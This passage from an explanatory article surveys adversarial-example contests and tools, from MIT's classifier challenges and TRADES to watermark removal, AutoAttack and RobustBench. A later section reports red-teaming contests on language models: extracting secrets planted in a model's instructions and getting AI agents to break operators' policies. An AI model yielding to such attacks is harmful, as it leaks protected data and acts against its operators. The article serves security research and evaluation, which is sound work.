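| Boundary Attack, Perlin noise | Chosen label | 15.1 |
| Boundary Attack, Perlin noise and surrogate gradients | Chosen label | 9.5 |

Random guessing with Perlin noise was enough to reach the top ten of the untargeted track, which suggests that most entrants used their queries poorly. The surrogates were just two of the organisers' public baseline models. A poor surrogate only slows this attack down, whereas a pure transfer attack fails if its examples don't transfer.

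Petuum-CMU nevertheless won the targeted track with what was essentially a transfer attack. The team ran three white-box attacks on a pair of adversarially trained surrogates and kept the smallest change that worked. In its published pseudocode, the attack queries the target only to check the three candidates. With a limit of 1,000 queries, a good surrogate could help an attacker more than the queries did.

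### TRADES, the winning defence

All three winning defences used adversarial training. Petuum-CMU's version was TRADES, introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019). TRADES builds on the fact that the share of images an attacker can get misclassified equals the share the model already misclassifies plus the share it classifies correctly but that lies too close to its decision boundary.

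Reducing a classifier's ordinary errors can increase its errors under attack, and vice versa. Suppose the inputs are points on a line and the correct label alternates between A and B every ε. A classifier that follows this pattern makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker who can move a point by ε can always push it into a neighbouring segment. A classifier that always answers "A" is wrong half the time, whether or not it is attacked.

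TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the training loss:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image x with its label y. The second compares the model's predictions for x and the altered image x′, and is large when an allowed change to the image can greatly change the prediction. The MIT group's method instead compares the prediction for x′ with the correct label and has no separate term for clean images.

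During training, PGD searches for the x′ that makes the second term largest. TRADES starts this search from x plus a tiny amount of random noise, because at x itself the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

The factor 1/λ sets how much robustness counts. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1, Zhang and colleagues measured these accuracies for a small residual network:

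| 1/λ | Clean images | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The contest entry averaged the class scores of three networks trained this way, giving half the weight to the largest. Zhang and colleagues report that it beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance, although the official ranking used the median distance.

The Wilson team, in second place, trained on both PGD examples and transferred ones. It stopped each transfer attack as soon as the example fooled a defended model, so harder images received larger changes. It also averaged three networks, mainly to recover some of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. JeromeR trained its defence on the closest adversarial examples its own attack could find, with changes capped at an L2 length of 2.

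### The winning defences under white-box attack

After the contest, the organisers retested the three winning defences and two baseline models with four gradient-based attacks that had full access to each model. The winners had been substantially more robust than the baselines against attacks limited to 1,000 queries, but the organisers found that this improvement carried over to the white-box test only "to a small extent".

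A defence can raise its contest score by moving the boundary further from the images, which makes it more robust, or by making the nearest part of the boundary harder to find with 1,000 labels and the attackers' surrogates. The score alone doesn't show which happened, but the white-box result suggests that the second explains much of the winners' lead over the baselines. TRADES may still help against white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' larger network kept 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the MIT group's.

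The attacks also improved. With the same 1,000 queries, the five winning untargeted attacks came much closer to the white-box results than the organisers' baseline attacks had. They still fell short of those results, so the distances in the contest overstate how large a change an attacker needs. Based on these findings, the organisers warned that a deployed system isn't safe just because it hides its weights or limits the number of queries.

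## How have later contests changed the target, the limits and the judging?

Most later contests dropped the pixel limit or replaced it with a looser rule, for example that a person must still recognise the picture. Their targets have included watermark detectors, chatbots and models that answer questions about traffic. A script could score the MIT challenges by comparing two labels, but that doesn't work when an image has no agreed label or when the model answers in sentences. In those cases, organisers have used human judges, AI judges and secrets planted in the target.

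| Contest | What attackers had | What they could submit | How organisers judged success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Adversarial Examples, 2018 | Code and weights | Any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle | Unanimous human labels | One defence passed the warm-up, and the main contest apparently never ran |
| CVPR 2021, white-box | Gradients while the attack ran | Changes of up to 8 (CIFAR-10) or 4 (ImageNet) per pixel value | Comparison with the correct label | Best attack caused 51.1% errors |
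| CVPR 2021, unrestricted | No weights | Any change that kept the photograph's meaning | Five people per image in the final | Winner earned 2,210 of 5,000 points |
| NeurIPS 2024, watermarks | Watermarked images, sometimes the method's name | Any change that kept the image's quality | Detector and quality measures, then people | Top five teams removed at least 89% on average |
| ICML 2024, image chatbot | A public model | Altered inputs, scored for similarity | Attack rates on three criteria | Winner reached 60.5% |
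| SaTML 2024, language models | Chat access | Messages | Match with a planted secret | Attackers broke every defence |
| Agent red-teaming, 2025 | Access to running agents | Text for the agent to read | Whether the agent broke a policy | Over 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts |
| CVPR 2026, driving models | One known model, one hidden | Altered camera images and text added to questions | A language model | Winner scored 76.6 of 100 |

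### Any picture of a bird or a bicycle

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers didn't start from an original image, so there was no change to limit. An attacker could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, and won if the defender's model confidently mistook one for the other. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) suggested photographing birds, rendering them with 3D software or producing them with a generative model.

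When an attack doesn't start from an original image, someone has to look at the picture to determine its correct label. The organisers planned to show each image to several people and accept it only if all of them called it an obvious bird or an obvious bicycle, which ruled out a bird riding a bicycle. Defenders could appeal the labellers' decisions. The task was easy for people, and ordinary classifiers could label normal test photographs perfectly, so a defender couldn't blame a mistake on a hard picture.

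Models could also abstain. In the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, abstaining counted as a success for the attacker, but here a model could abstain on every adversarial image and still win. To rule out models that always abstained, the organisers required each one to classify at least 80% of a private set of normal photographs, with no errors among those it classified.

A single confident mistake was enough to defeat a defence in this contest. A model that made one such mistake on 10,000 attacked images would score 99.99% on the MIT leaderboards but lose here. Attackers would have the code and the weights. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize pool, and the other half was for attackers. Each team could submit only ten attacks a day, because people had to check them.

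Before the main contest, defenders had to beat three fixed attacks in a warm-up. One set of 1,000 images came from SPSA, a score-based attack that estimates the gradient from random changes, under an L-infinity limit. Another 1,000 images were rotated or shifted, and 100 came from the Boundary Attack under an L2 limit. The project's page on GitHub lists the results, with models allowed to abstain on a fifth of the images:

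| Classifier | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADES, January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato's entry, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The organisers also tested a network trained by the MIT group's method on a two-class version of MNIST. Its accuracy was 19.6% under SPSA and 0% under each of the other attacks.

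Brown and colleagues had expected some entrants to tailor their defences to the three attacks, so a perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of how a defence would handle any other image. The main contest was meant to provide better evidence, but it doesn't seem to have taken place. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project page, includes an April 2020 notice that the organisers were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the contest. *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a repository listing updated in December 2025, gives 17 September 2020 as the date of the last code change. One user asked whether the organisers had abandoned the contest, according to Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests*.

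### Attack programs against unseen defences

In 2021, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Alibaba Group ran two contests that each adopted part of the plan, as part of a workshop at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. One gave attackers full access to the defences but kept the pixel limit. The other dropped the limit and used human judges, but did not release the models' weights.

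*Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes the white-box contest, in which entrants submitted attack programs and the organisers ran them on their ARES software. The programs first attacked 15 published defences, 13 for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, on 1,000 images from each dataset. The best 100 teams then faced 15 different defences, which the organisers kept secret. The best 20 faced the same secret defences in a final, with 10,000 images from each dataset. All the defences used adversarial training and gave usable gradients.

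A program could compute gradients through a secret network while running, but its author couldn't tune it to that network beforehand. The contest therefore measured how well an attack works on defences its author has never seen, which a leaderboard for a single network can't measure.

The organisers also required attacks to compute, on average, fewer than 100 gradients and 200 predictions per image. Tuned PGD had used up to 1.8 million gradient steps on a single image against the MNIST leaderboard's network.

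More than 1,600 teams took part. The score was the error rate, averaged over the 15 defences:

| Team | Final | Second stage | First stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| green hand | 51.104% | 50.93% | 52.53% |
| UM-SIAT | 50.961% | 50.65% | 52.39% |
| S3L | 50.955% | 50.56% | 52.13% |
| BorderLine | 50.895% | 50.69% | 52.40% |
| Kanra | 50.888% | 50.65% | 52.18% |
| BalaBala2020 | 50.887% | 50.55% | 51.89% |

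In the final, each program attacked 10,000 images on each of 15 defences, for a total of 150,000 attempts. First place had about 325 more successes than sixth, and fifth had only one or two more than sixth. But the winner led at every stage, so its rank is less likely to be due to luck.

Because computation was so limited, the teams competed largely on how they allocated it. S3L found that about half of the images were easy to break and about 40% were almost impossible, so the remaining 10% decided the ranking. For example, if an attack can compute 100,000 gradients for 1,000 images, an even split gives each image 100. If it instead breaks the 500 easy images in 10 steps each and gives up on the 400 nearly impossible ones after 5, it uses 7,000 gradients and has 930 left for each of the last 100 images.

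It is hard to recognise early that an attack on an image will fail. S3L attacked each image with a larger change than the rules allowed, for example twice the limit, and dropped the image if that failed. The team estimated that this wrongly excluded about one image in 10,000. The winners also skipped images whose loss stayed low. Both teams started from Output Diversified Initialization, the method that had led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2020, and made the steps smaller as each run progressed.

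UM-SIAT's program had to choose its own attack strategy, a choice that someone who knew the network could have made by hand. It first tested the network with ten steps of an untargeted attack, followed by steps aimed at the three most promising wrong classes. If accuracy dropped sharply during the targeted steps, the program used the rest of its budget to target the nine most promising wrong classes one at a time, much like MultiTargeted. Otherwise it kept using the untargeted loss.

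### People as judges of altered photographs

The other 2021 contest had no pixel limit, but unlike the bird-or-bicycle challenge it gave attackers a photograph to start from. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) report in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* that they picked 15,000 ImageNet photographs that the target networks classified correctly. Any error on the altered version therefore came from the attack, whereas the MIT scores include errors that the networks make on clean images.

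The contest had three stages with 5,000 photographs each. A formula scored the first two:

$$100\times A\times\sqrt{1-\frac{\min(F,200)}{200}}\times\sqrt{1-2\,(P-0.2)}$$

A is the share of images that fooled the targets. F, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how much the altered images as a group differ from the clean ones in a network's features. P, or LPIPS, also uses a network's features but compares each altered image with its original. The organisers treated P values below 0.2 as 0.2 and values above 0.7 as 0.7. They included P to stop entrants from submitting unrelated pictures already known to fool classifiers. An attack with a success rate of 90%, an F of 50 and a P of 0.3 would score 100 × 0.9 × 0.866 × 0.894, or about 70.

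In the final, five human judges compared each successful image with its original. If most thought the image's meaning had changed, it earned nothing. Otherwise it earned up to one point, depending on their average rating for visual quality. With up to 20 finalists, 5,000 images each and five judges answering two questions per image, this could require a million judgements, which is presumably why the organisers left it until the final.

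About a hundred teams made 3,007 submissions. These were the top five:

| Team | Formula, first stage | Formula, second stage | Human score, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 81.98 | 74.93 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 42.40 | 57.32 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 84.69 | 63.31 | 1,861 |
| Advers | 87.80 | 66.27 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 71.17 | 56.37 | 1,805 |

Advers had the best formula score of the five in the first stage but finished fourth, while GoodAdv had by far the worst and finished second. The human judges probably explain only part of this. The photographs were new each time, and GoodAdv must have improved its attack between the first two stages, because its success rate rose from 46% to 76% against larger networks.

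The winners of the unrestricted contest still limited how much each pixel could change. For each photograph they tried limits of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64, and stopped when a separate group of eight networks, which stood in for the unknown targets, gave the correct class a probability below 1%. Keeping the L-infinity change small is an easy way to keep a photograph recognisable, even if it's a poor measure of what people notice. The judges gave the team's successful images an average of only 2.85 out of 5.

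Replacing the people with software would have been much cheaper, but Fazlija's SCOOTER project found that automated vision systems don't match human perception. Its benchmark contains more than 34,000 human ratings of real and adversarial images. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, was good enough for a preliminary check, but it consistently detected the adversarial images from only four of the six attacks tested.

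### Removing watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden in an image so that software with the right key can later recognise the image, for example as the output of an AI system. The detector is in effect a binary classifier, so removing the watermark is an adversarial attack on it.

Erasing the Invisible (2024), a contest at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), had two tracks. In the black-box track, entrants got watermarked images and no information about the watermarking method. In the "beige-box" track, they also learned which method had produced each watermark, but not the method's settings. The contest received 2,722 submissions from 298 teams (Ding and colleagues, *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, 2025).

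Each track had 300 images, and teams could have their results scored up to five times a day. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, explain the two parts of the score. The detection score d was the share of attacked images that the detector still recognised. The organisers had set the detector to raise a false alarm on 0.1% of images without a watermark, since a detector that flags everything would be impossible to evade and useless. The quality score q combined eight measures of how much the image had suffered. Lower was better for both, and the published totals match

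$$\text{total}=\sqrt{d^2+q^2}$$

With this formula, a team can improve its total by leaving a few more watermarks in place if image quality improves enough. Shamshad and colleagues' first version for the beige-box track had a detection score of 0.023 and a quality score of 0.192, for a total of 0.193. After they repaired the colours and contrast, detection worsened to 0.037, which meant about four more detected images out of 300, but quality improved to 0.153 and the total to 0.157.

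A team could also tune its images to the eight measures without making them look better to a person. To prevent this, the organisers had human judges choose the winners.

Shamshad and colleagues won both tracks. The detector still found watermarks in about 13 of their 300 black-box images and 11 of their beige-box ones, so knowing the method's name seems to have made little difference to how many they removed, although the tracks used different images. It did change the team's approach. Half the beige-box watermarks were a variant of a method called TreeRing, and the team could disrupt these by shifting the picture seven pixels sideways. Hardly anyone would notice such a shift, but it can change pixels along sharp edges by far more than any L-infinity limit in the earlier contests allowed.

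Ding and colleagues report that the five best teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping image quality high. These attackers did much better than those who attacked the MIT networks, whose designers had trained them against the attack they expected.

### When the target answers in sentences

A chatbot's answer is harder to judge than a classifier's label, which is either right or wrong. The answer can be partly right, or correct but misleading. A chatbot may also refuse a request and then comply with half of it, or answer the same question differently on different occasions. Organisers therefore need a rule for which answers count as failures, and a person or program to apply it thousands of times.

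In 2024, CVPR hosted a black-box contest on vision models for driving. CVPR (2024) lists a team from Fudan University as the winner, and the team's paper, *PG-Attack* (2024), reports that its attack also deceived general-purpose models such as GPT-4V. In a 2026 contest on driving models, the targets answered questions about a traffic scene from six camera images, and another language model judged the entries. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) report in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* that entrants could alter the images and add text after each question, but could not change the question itself.

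For each question, the judge compared the model's answer with a reference answer and gave it a correctness score G from 0 to 100. The attacker's score was

$$(100-G)\times S\times 0.99^{x}$$

where S, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the six altered images are to the originals, and x is the number of characters added to the question. If the judge gives an answer 20 points and the images are 0.95 similar, the attack earns 80 × 0.95 = 76. Adding 50 characters of text multiplies this by 0.605 and leaves 46. Most of the leading teams therefore concentrated on the images.

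Fifty-four teams entered and 21 reached the second phase, in which half the score came from a model called Dolphins that the organisers kept hidden. The team that had led the first phase with 56.81 finished fifth, while another rose from 18th to second. MR-CAS won with 76.63, and the runner-up had 75.93. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the same submission could score slightly differently each time because the models' outputs can vary, so a lead of 0.70 points isn't decisive.

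The scenes and one of the models were new, so the jump in the top score from 57 to 77 doesn't necessarily mean that attacks improved. The score also includes errors that a model makes without an attack. If the judge gives a model's ordinary answers 60 points on average, an entrant who changes nothing scores 40.

The leaderboard of an earlier contest shows how large this effect might be. In the ICML 2024 Workshop's *Track I* (2024), teams attacked LLaVA-1.5, a public model that answers questions about images, and tried to make its answers less helpful, honest or harmless. The winner had an overall attack rate of 60.47%. The fourth-placed team had 48.63%, although its similarity scores were 1 for both images and text, which suggests that it had changed very little. Four of the top six teams also had exactly the same attack rate for harmlessness, 38.22%, most likely because the model failed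 this often without an attack. If the fourth-placed team's overall rate is also close to the model's failure rate without an attack, the winner's attack added only about 12 percentage points.

Organisers can avoid the need for a judge by planting a secret for attackers to recover, because a program can check each answer against the original. For a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, the organisers hid a string of characters in the instructions given to a language model. Teams first built defences to stop the model from revealing the string, then tried to extract the secrets that other teams' defences protected. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, who ran the contest, collected over 137,000 attack conversations and reported that attackers got past every defence at least once. However, this method only detects failures that reveal something specific,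 so it would miss dangerous advice from a model that kept its secret.

A similar approach is possible with AI agents, which can use tools and act on a user's behalf, when a forbidden action leaves a trace, such as a payment the agent shouldn't have made. Zou, Lin and colleagues ran a public contest on 22 agents in 44 simulated workplaces and reported the results in 2025. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their operators' policies, and over 60,000 of those attempts succeeded.

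That is a success rate of only about 3.3%, but an average over attempts is a poor measure of security when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent and each had a 3.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but when Zou and colleagues tested agents with a selection of the strongest attacks, nearly all the agents broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 tries.

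Such a low success rate also makes the results more sensitive to judging errors. A judge that mistook 1% of 1.74 million failed attempts for successes would add more than 17,000 false successes. A planted secret largely avoids this problem, and human reviewers can reduce it by checking the attempts an automated judge marks as successful. Successes that the judge missed are much harder to find, because they are scattered among well over a million failures.

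## What did the challenges leave in open-source software?

The MIT challenges' clearest contribution to open-source software is their networks. Foolbox, an attack library from the University of Tübingen, uses the formerly secret MNIST network as the example in its instructions for downloading model weights. Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, now the standard test for CIFAR-10 defences, are versions of attacks that once appeared on the challenge leaderboards.

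Many libraries include PGD, but this is only weak evidence that they drew on the MIT code, because PGD is a short formula that any programmer can implement from the 2017 paper. Shared code, models or authors are better evidence.

### What the MIT repositories supplied

The two repositories let a user train a network, attack it, check the altered images and compute a score without writing any code. A single settings file held the perturbation limit, the number and size of the PGD steps, the choice of loss and whether to start from a random point. A separate script tested each saved version of the network during training.

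Later researchers mostly reused the parts of the challenges they needed. Many downloaded the networks and attacked them, while Tramèr and Boneh trained new ones with the MNIST challenge's design. The pair combined their own code for PGD and rotations with attacks from two libraries, because no single library had every attack they needed.

The original code ran on the 2017 version of TensorFlow, but much of the field later moved to another framework, PyTorch. Sung (2020), in *pytorch adversarial training*, reimplemented adversarial training in PyTorch and changed the default learning rate and the network's activation function to match the CIFAR-10 challenge. Even if every line of code is new, the port derives directly from the challenge because it copies the MIT group's choices.

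### CleverHans, Foolbox and other attack libraries

The *attacks module* documentation for CleverHans, a library that Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot managed at Google Brain, lists a class named MadryEtAl. It is a subclass of the library's general PGD attack and is described only as "The attack from Madry et al 2017". The name credits the paper but doesn't show that any code came from the challenges.

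CleverHans also had a folder of example scripts, partly to help users start competing in adversarial example contests. The developers didn't name the contests in their description of version 3.0.1, copied on Ecosyste.ms, so it's unclear from that description whether the folder included code for the MIT ones. They warned that they might delete broken examples without notice.

The people listed as contributors to this library were largely the same people who ran and won the contests. Kurakin and Goodfellow organised the 2017 NIPS contest, Papernot and Jonas Rauber organised the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, and Tom Brown and Catherine Olsson worked on the bird-or-bicycle challenge. Yinpeng Dong, Cihang Xie and Yash Sharma won contest tracks.

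Foolbox has the closest link to the MIT networks. Version 2.0.0 introduced a "model and defense zoo", according to release notes on PyUp. A user gives Foolbox the address of a code repository, which must contain a function that loads the network, and Foolbox returns a model that any of its attacks can run on. The documentation's examples include the Tübingen group's copies of both MIT challenges, and Foolbox 3.0.1 still used the secret MNIST network as its download example.

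The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM started, is connected to the challenges only indirectly, because it includes an attack from AutoAttack. AdverTorch, a smaller library for PyTorch, has many of the same well-known attacks, but that alone doesn't show a connection to the challenges.

*AdvSecureNet* (2024), which introduces a rival toolkit, counted the attacks in each library in June 2024 and judged whether anyone still maintained it:

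| Library | Attacks | Maintained | Closest link to the contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 60 | Yes | Includes an AutoAttack component |
| Foolbox | 31 | No | Distributes the MIT networks; used in the 2018 contest |
| ARES | 28 | No | Ran a 2021 contest |
| AdverTorch | 17 | No | Resemblance only |
| CleverHans | 8 | No | Attack class named after the 2017 paper; shared authors |

The records support the claim that CleverHans is unmaintained, even though a rival has a reason to make it. The latest release is 4.0.0, and Ecosyste.ms recorded no code changes for almost two years. The count of eight probably refers to version 4.0.0. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, version 4 dropped the old TensorFlow code, which the developers moved to a separate folder. The MadryEtAl class is part of that older code.

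### Contest toolkits

Contests in which teams submit programs need more software than the MIT challenges did, because every attack must be able to run against every defence. The organisers of the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* planned to adapt some code and tutorials from the 2017 NIPS contest. They also drew on the Robust Vision Benchmark, which three of them had run continuously since August 2017. It tested submitted models against submitted attacks, which had access to the models' gradients and confidence scores.

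Their development package contained template entries, tutorials, all the baseline attacks and models, 500 images and a tool for testing an entry locally. Entrants used the baselines in their own entries as well as for comparison. Cheng and Dong, the runners-up in the untargeted track, found their starting images by transferring an attack from one of the baseline models.

The starter code for the *Adversarial Vision Challenge* used Foolbox. A defender wrapped a network as a Foolbox model and passed it to a small server program. An attacker's program connected to the server and sent queries. Wieland Brendel, Rauber and Matthias Bethge worked on both Foolbox and the contest. Petuum-CMU, which won two tracks, took all three of its white-box attacks from Foolbox: FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary.

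In the 2018 contest, teams had to release their code as open source to be eligible for the final scoring. The MIT group had only encouraged entrants to disclose their methods. The 2018 rule let other researchers rerun a winning attack instead of reconstructing it from a one-line description on a leaderboard.

One attack from that contest, by Rony and Hafemann, is now in the Foolbox and AdvLib libraries. It sets the direction and the length of a change separately. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 gradient-based attacks and ranked Rony and Hafemann's first under an L2 limit on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Rony helped run this comparison, although it scored all the attacks automatically and by the same formula.

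Tsinghua University's ARES started as research software, and the 2021 white-box contest later ran entries on it. Dong, who had won in 2017 and come second in 2018, was also involved in that contest.

### TRADES: a defence with its own leaderboard

Zhang and colleagues copied the format of the MIT challenges, but not the code, when they released TRADES, the defence that had won the 2018 contest. They published trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, invited researchers to attack them, and listed the results on a leaderboard.

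The leaderboard listed the CIFAR-10 network at 56.53% accuracy. Gowal and colleagues then attacked it with MultiTargeted, which aims at one wrong class at a time, and lowered its accuracy to 53.07%. The attack fooled the network on 346 more images, a weakness its developers had missed. By comparison, all the improvements after the ten-restart PGD entry fooled the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network on only 122 more images.

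The drawback of this format is that each new defence needs its own leaderboard, and each leaderboard needs skilled people willing to spend time on it. RobustML, a website that collected defenders' claims alongside outside evaluations, had this problem. It ran no attacks itself, and Croce and colleagues report that outsiders didn't submit evaluations often enough to keep the site up to date.

### AutoAttack

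AutoAttack replaces the volunteers with a fixed program. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released it in 2020 as a set of four attacks that a user can run without choosing any settings:

1. APGD-CE is PGD with the cross-entropy loss and a step size that the program adjusts during the run.
2. APGD-DLR is the same attack with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
3. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, in a version that targets particular classes, looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
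4. Square Attack makes random changes and uses only the network's outputs.

The second loss is there for networks whose large class scores make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. If a network multiplies all its scores by a constant, the difference of logits ratio divides the constant out:

$$L_{\text{DLR}}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 12 and the next two score 5 and 2, the loss is −(12 − 5)/(12 − 2) = −0.7. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this loss at −0.7 but changes the CW loss, which the MIT group offered in its sample attack, from −57 to −750.

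The attacks run in sequence, and each one gets only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The final score is the share of all images that survive. In an example from Croce and colleagues, a defended CIFAR-10 network classifies 46 of 50 clean images correctly. APGD-CE breaks 19 of the 46 and leaves 27. APGD-DLR breaks one more, so accuracy after two attacks is 26/50, or 52%. An ordinary PGD attack from Foolbox had left accuracy at 58% on the same images.

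This is the all-or-nothing rule from the 2018 CAAD contest, with four known attacks instead of 48 unknown ones. The order of the attacks mainly affects the running time.

Croce had entered two of the four attacks in the MIT challenges, Fast Adaptive Boundary on CIFAR-10 and Square Attack on MNIST. The two versions of APGD don't appear on the MNIST leaderboard, but they are based on the PGD attack that the organisers used for their seed entries.

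AutoAttack's version of Square Attack is much weaker than the leaderboard entry because it runs once per image, while the entry ran up to 50 times. Croce and colleagues describe a defence that kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.40% when they ran Square Attack 30 times. In the AutoAttack run, Square Attack had lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the white-box attacks finished, a typical sign of masked gradients. AutoAttack now prints a warning when its result may be unreliable.

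### RobustBench: fix the attack and invite defences

RobustBench, which Croce started with researchers from Tübingen, EPFL and Princeton in 2020, reverses the setup of the MIT challenge, in which the public submitted attacks on a fixed model. People submit models instead, and RobustBench runs the same attack, AutoAttack, on each one and ranks them by the accuracy that remains. The CIFAR-10 perturbation limit is the same as in the MIT challenge, 8 out of 255, and there is no closing date. Croce and colleagues considered deadlines a weakness of the NIPS contests, which could capture only the best defences of the moment.

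In the MIT format, many attackers target one network, which can give a tight upper bound on that network's robust accuracy. RobustBench's bounds are somewhat looser, but they can be compared across many networks because each faces the same attack. RobustBench's weakness is that defenders know the attack in advance and can tune a model to resist it, even unintentionally.

RobustBench therefore excludes the types of defence that standard attacks handle badly. A model must satisfy three rules:

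- **Its gradients must not be zero in general.** This excludes models that round their inputs, for example.
- **It must always give the same output for the same input.** The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge had the same rule.
- **It must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image.** Computing gradients through such a procedure is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and they promise to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for such models. They also note that Brown and colleagues had discussed some of the same restrictions for the warm-up of the bird-or-bicycle contest. RobustBench thus inherited something from an earlier contest, although its format is closer to the reverse of the MIT one.

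The other safeguard against tuning is that anyone can submit a stronger evaluation of a listed model. If it lowers the model's accuracy, the leaderboard shows the new figure in a separate column. Each listed model is therefore the subject of a small, continuing challenge like MIT's, with AutoAttack as the first entry.

The project's own table, in a copy from September 2025, has these models at the top for CIFAR-10:

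| Model | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16, modified | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

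The leading model classifies nearly 3,000 more attacked images correctly than the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network, which had 43.99% accuracy under the best attack on it. Some of that difference may exist because more people have tried to break the MIT network, but attackers would have to find thousands of missed adversarial examples for the leading model to account for the whole difference. The numbers in an architecture's name give its depth and width, so the leading model has 94 layers and is 16 times wider than the basic design.

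Which model ranks first depends on the column. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls MeanSparse the most robust, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. The project's table lists a lower 73.10%, most likely because an outside evaluation broke another 218 images. If so, the external attacks changed which model ranks first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks the Bartoldson model first.

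Bunzel mainly studies how much accuracy models lose on clean images when they are made robust. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard average 87.49% clean accuracy, compared with 99.50% for the best undefended model. Much of the gap comes from different architectures and training data. In the 41 cases where Bunzel found a result for the same architecture without adversarial training, the average loss was 7.92 points, close to the 7.9 points that the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network had lost.

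RobustBench still serves as a reference in 2026, but it seems to have nearly stopped growing. The newest of Bunzel's 98 models date from 2024. Ecosyste.ms recorded the last code change on 31 March 2025 and the last packaged release on 11 April 2025. The repository was still open to contributions in September 2025.

### The same attack in different libraries

All these tools assume that an attack behaves the same way in every implementation. Cinà and colleagues tested this with 102 implementations of the 20 attacks they studied, taken from six libraries and the inventors' own code. They allowed each implementation at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both predictions and gradient computations, and kept its default settings with few exceptions.

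They scored the attacks by "optimality", which covers all perturbation limits at once. For each limit, they plotted the accuracy that an attack left, and compared the area under this curve with the area under the curve for the best result that any of the attacks found on each image:

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}}$$

ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest limit at which the combined attacks break every image, and the A's are the two areas. Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, so that an attack that never works has an area of 9. If the best combined area is 3 and one attack's area is 4.5, that attack scores (9 − 4.5)/(9 − 3), or 75%. The score is not an accuracy, and a gap of 20 points in optimality doesn't mean that an attack missed 20% of the images.

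These are some of the results for APGD, the attack that makes up half of AutoAttack:

| Dataset | Distance | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | Original code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| ImageNet | L2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | AdvLib, 97.0% | Original code, 39.1% |

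Cinà and colleagues traced ART's drop to one default setting, which starts APGD from five random points instead of the original's one. APGD normally works at a fixed perturbation limit, so the benchmark ran it at a series of limits to find the smallest at which it succeeded. With five starts, the attack used up its 2,000 passes before it reached the smaller limits. More restarts could only help on the MIT leaderboards, which did not take computation into account. The drop therefore shows that ART's default is poorly suited to this test, not that its version of APGD is broken.

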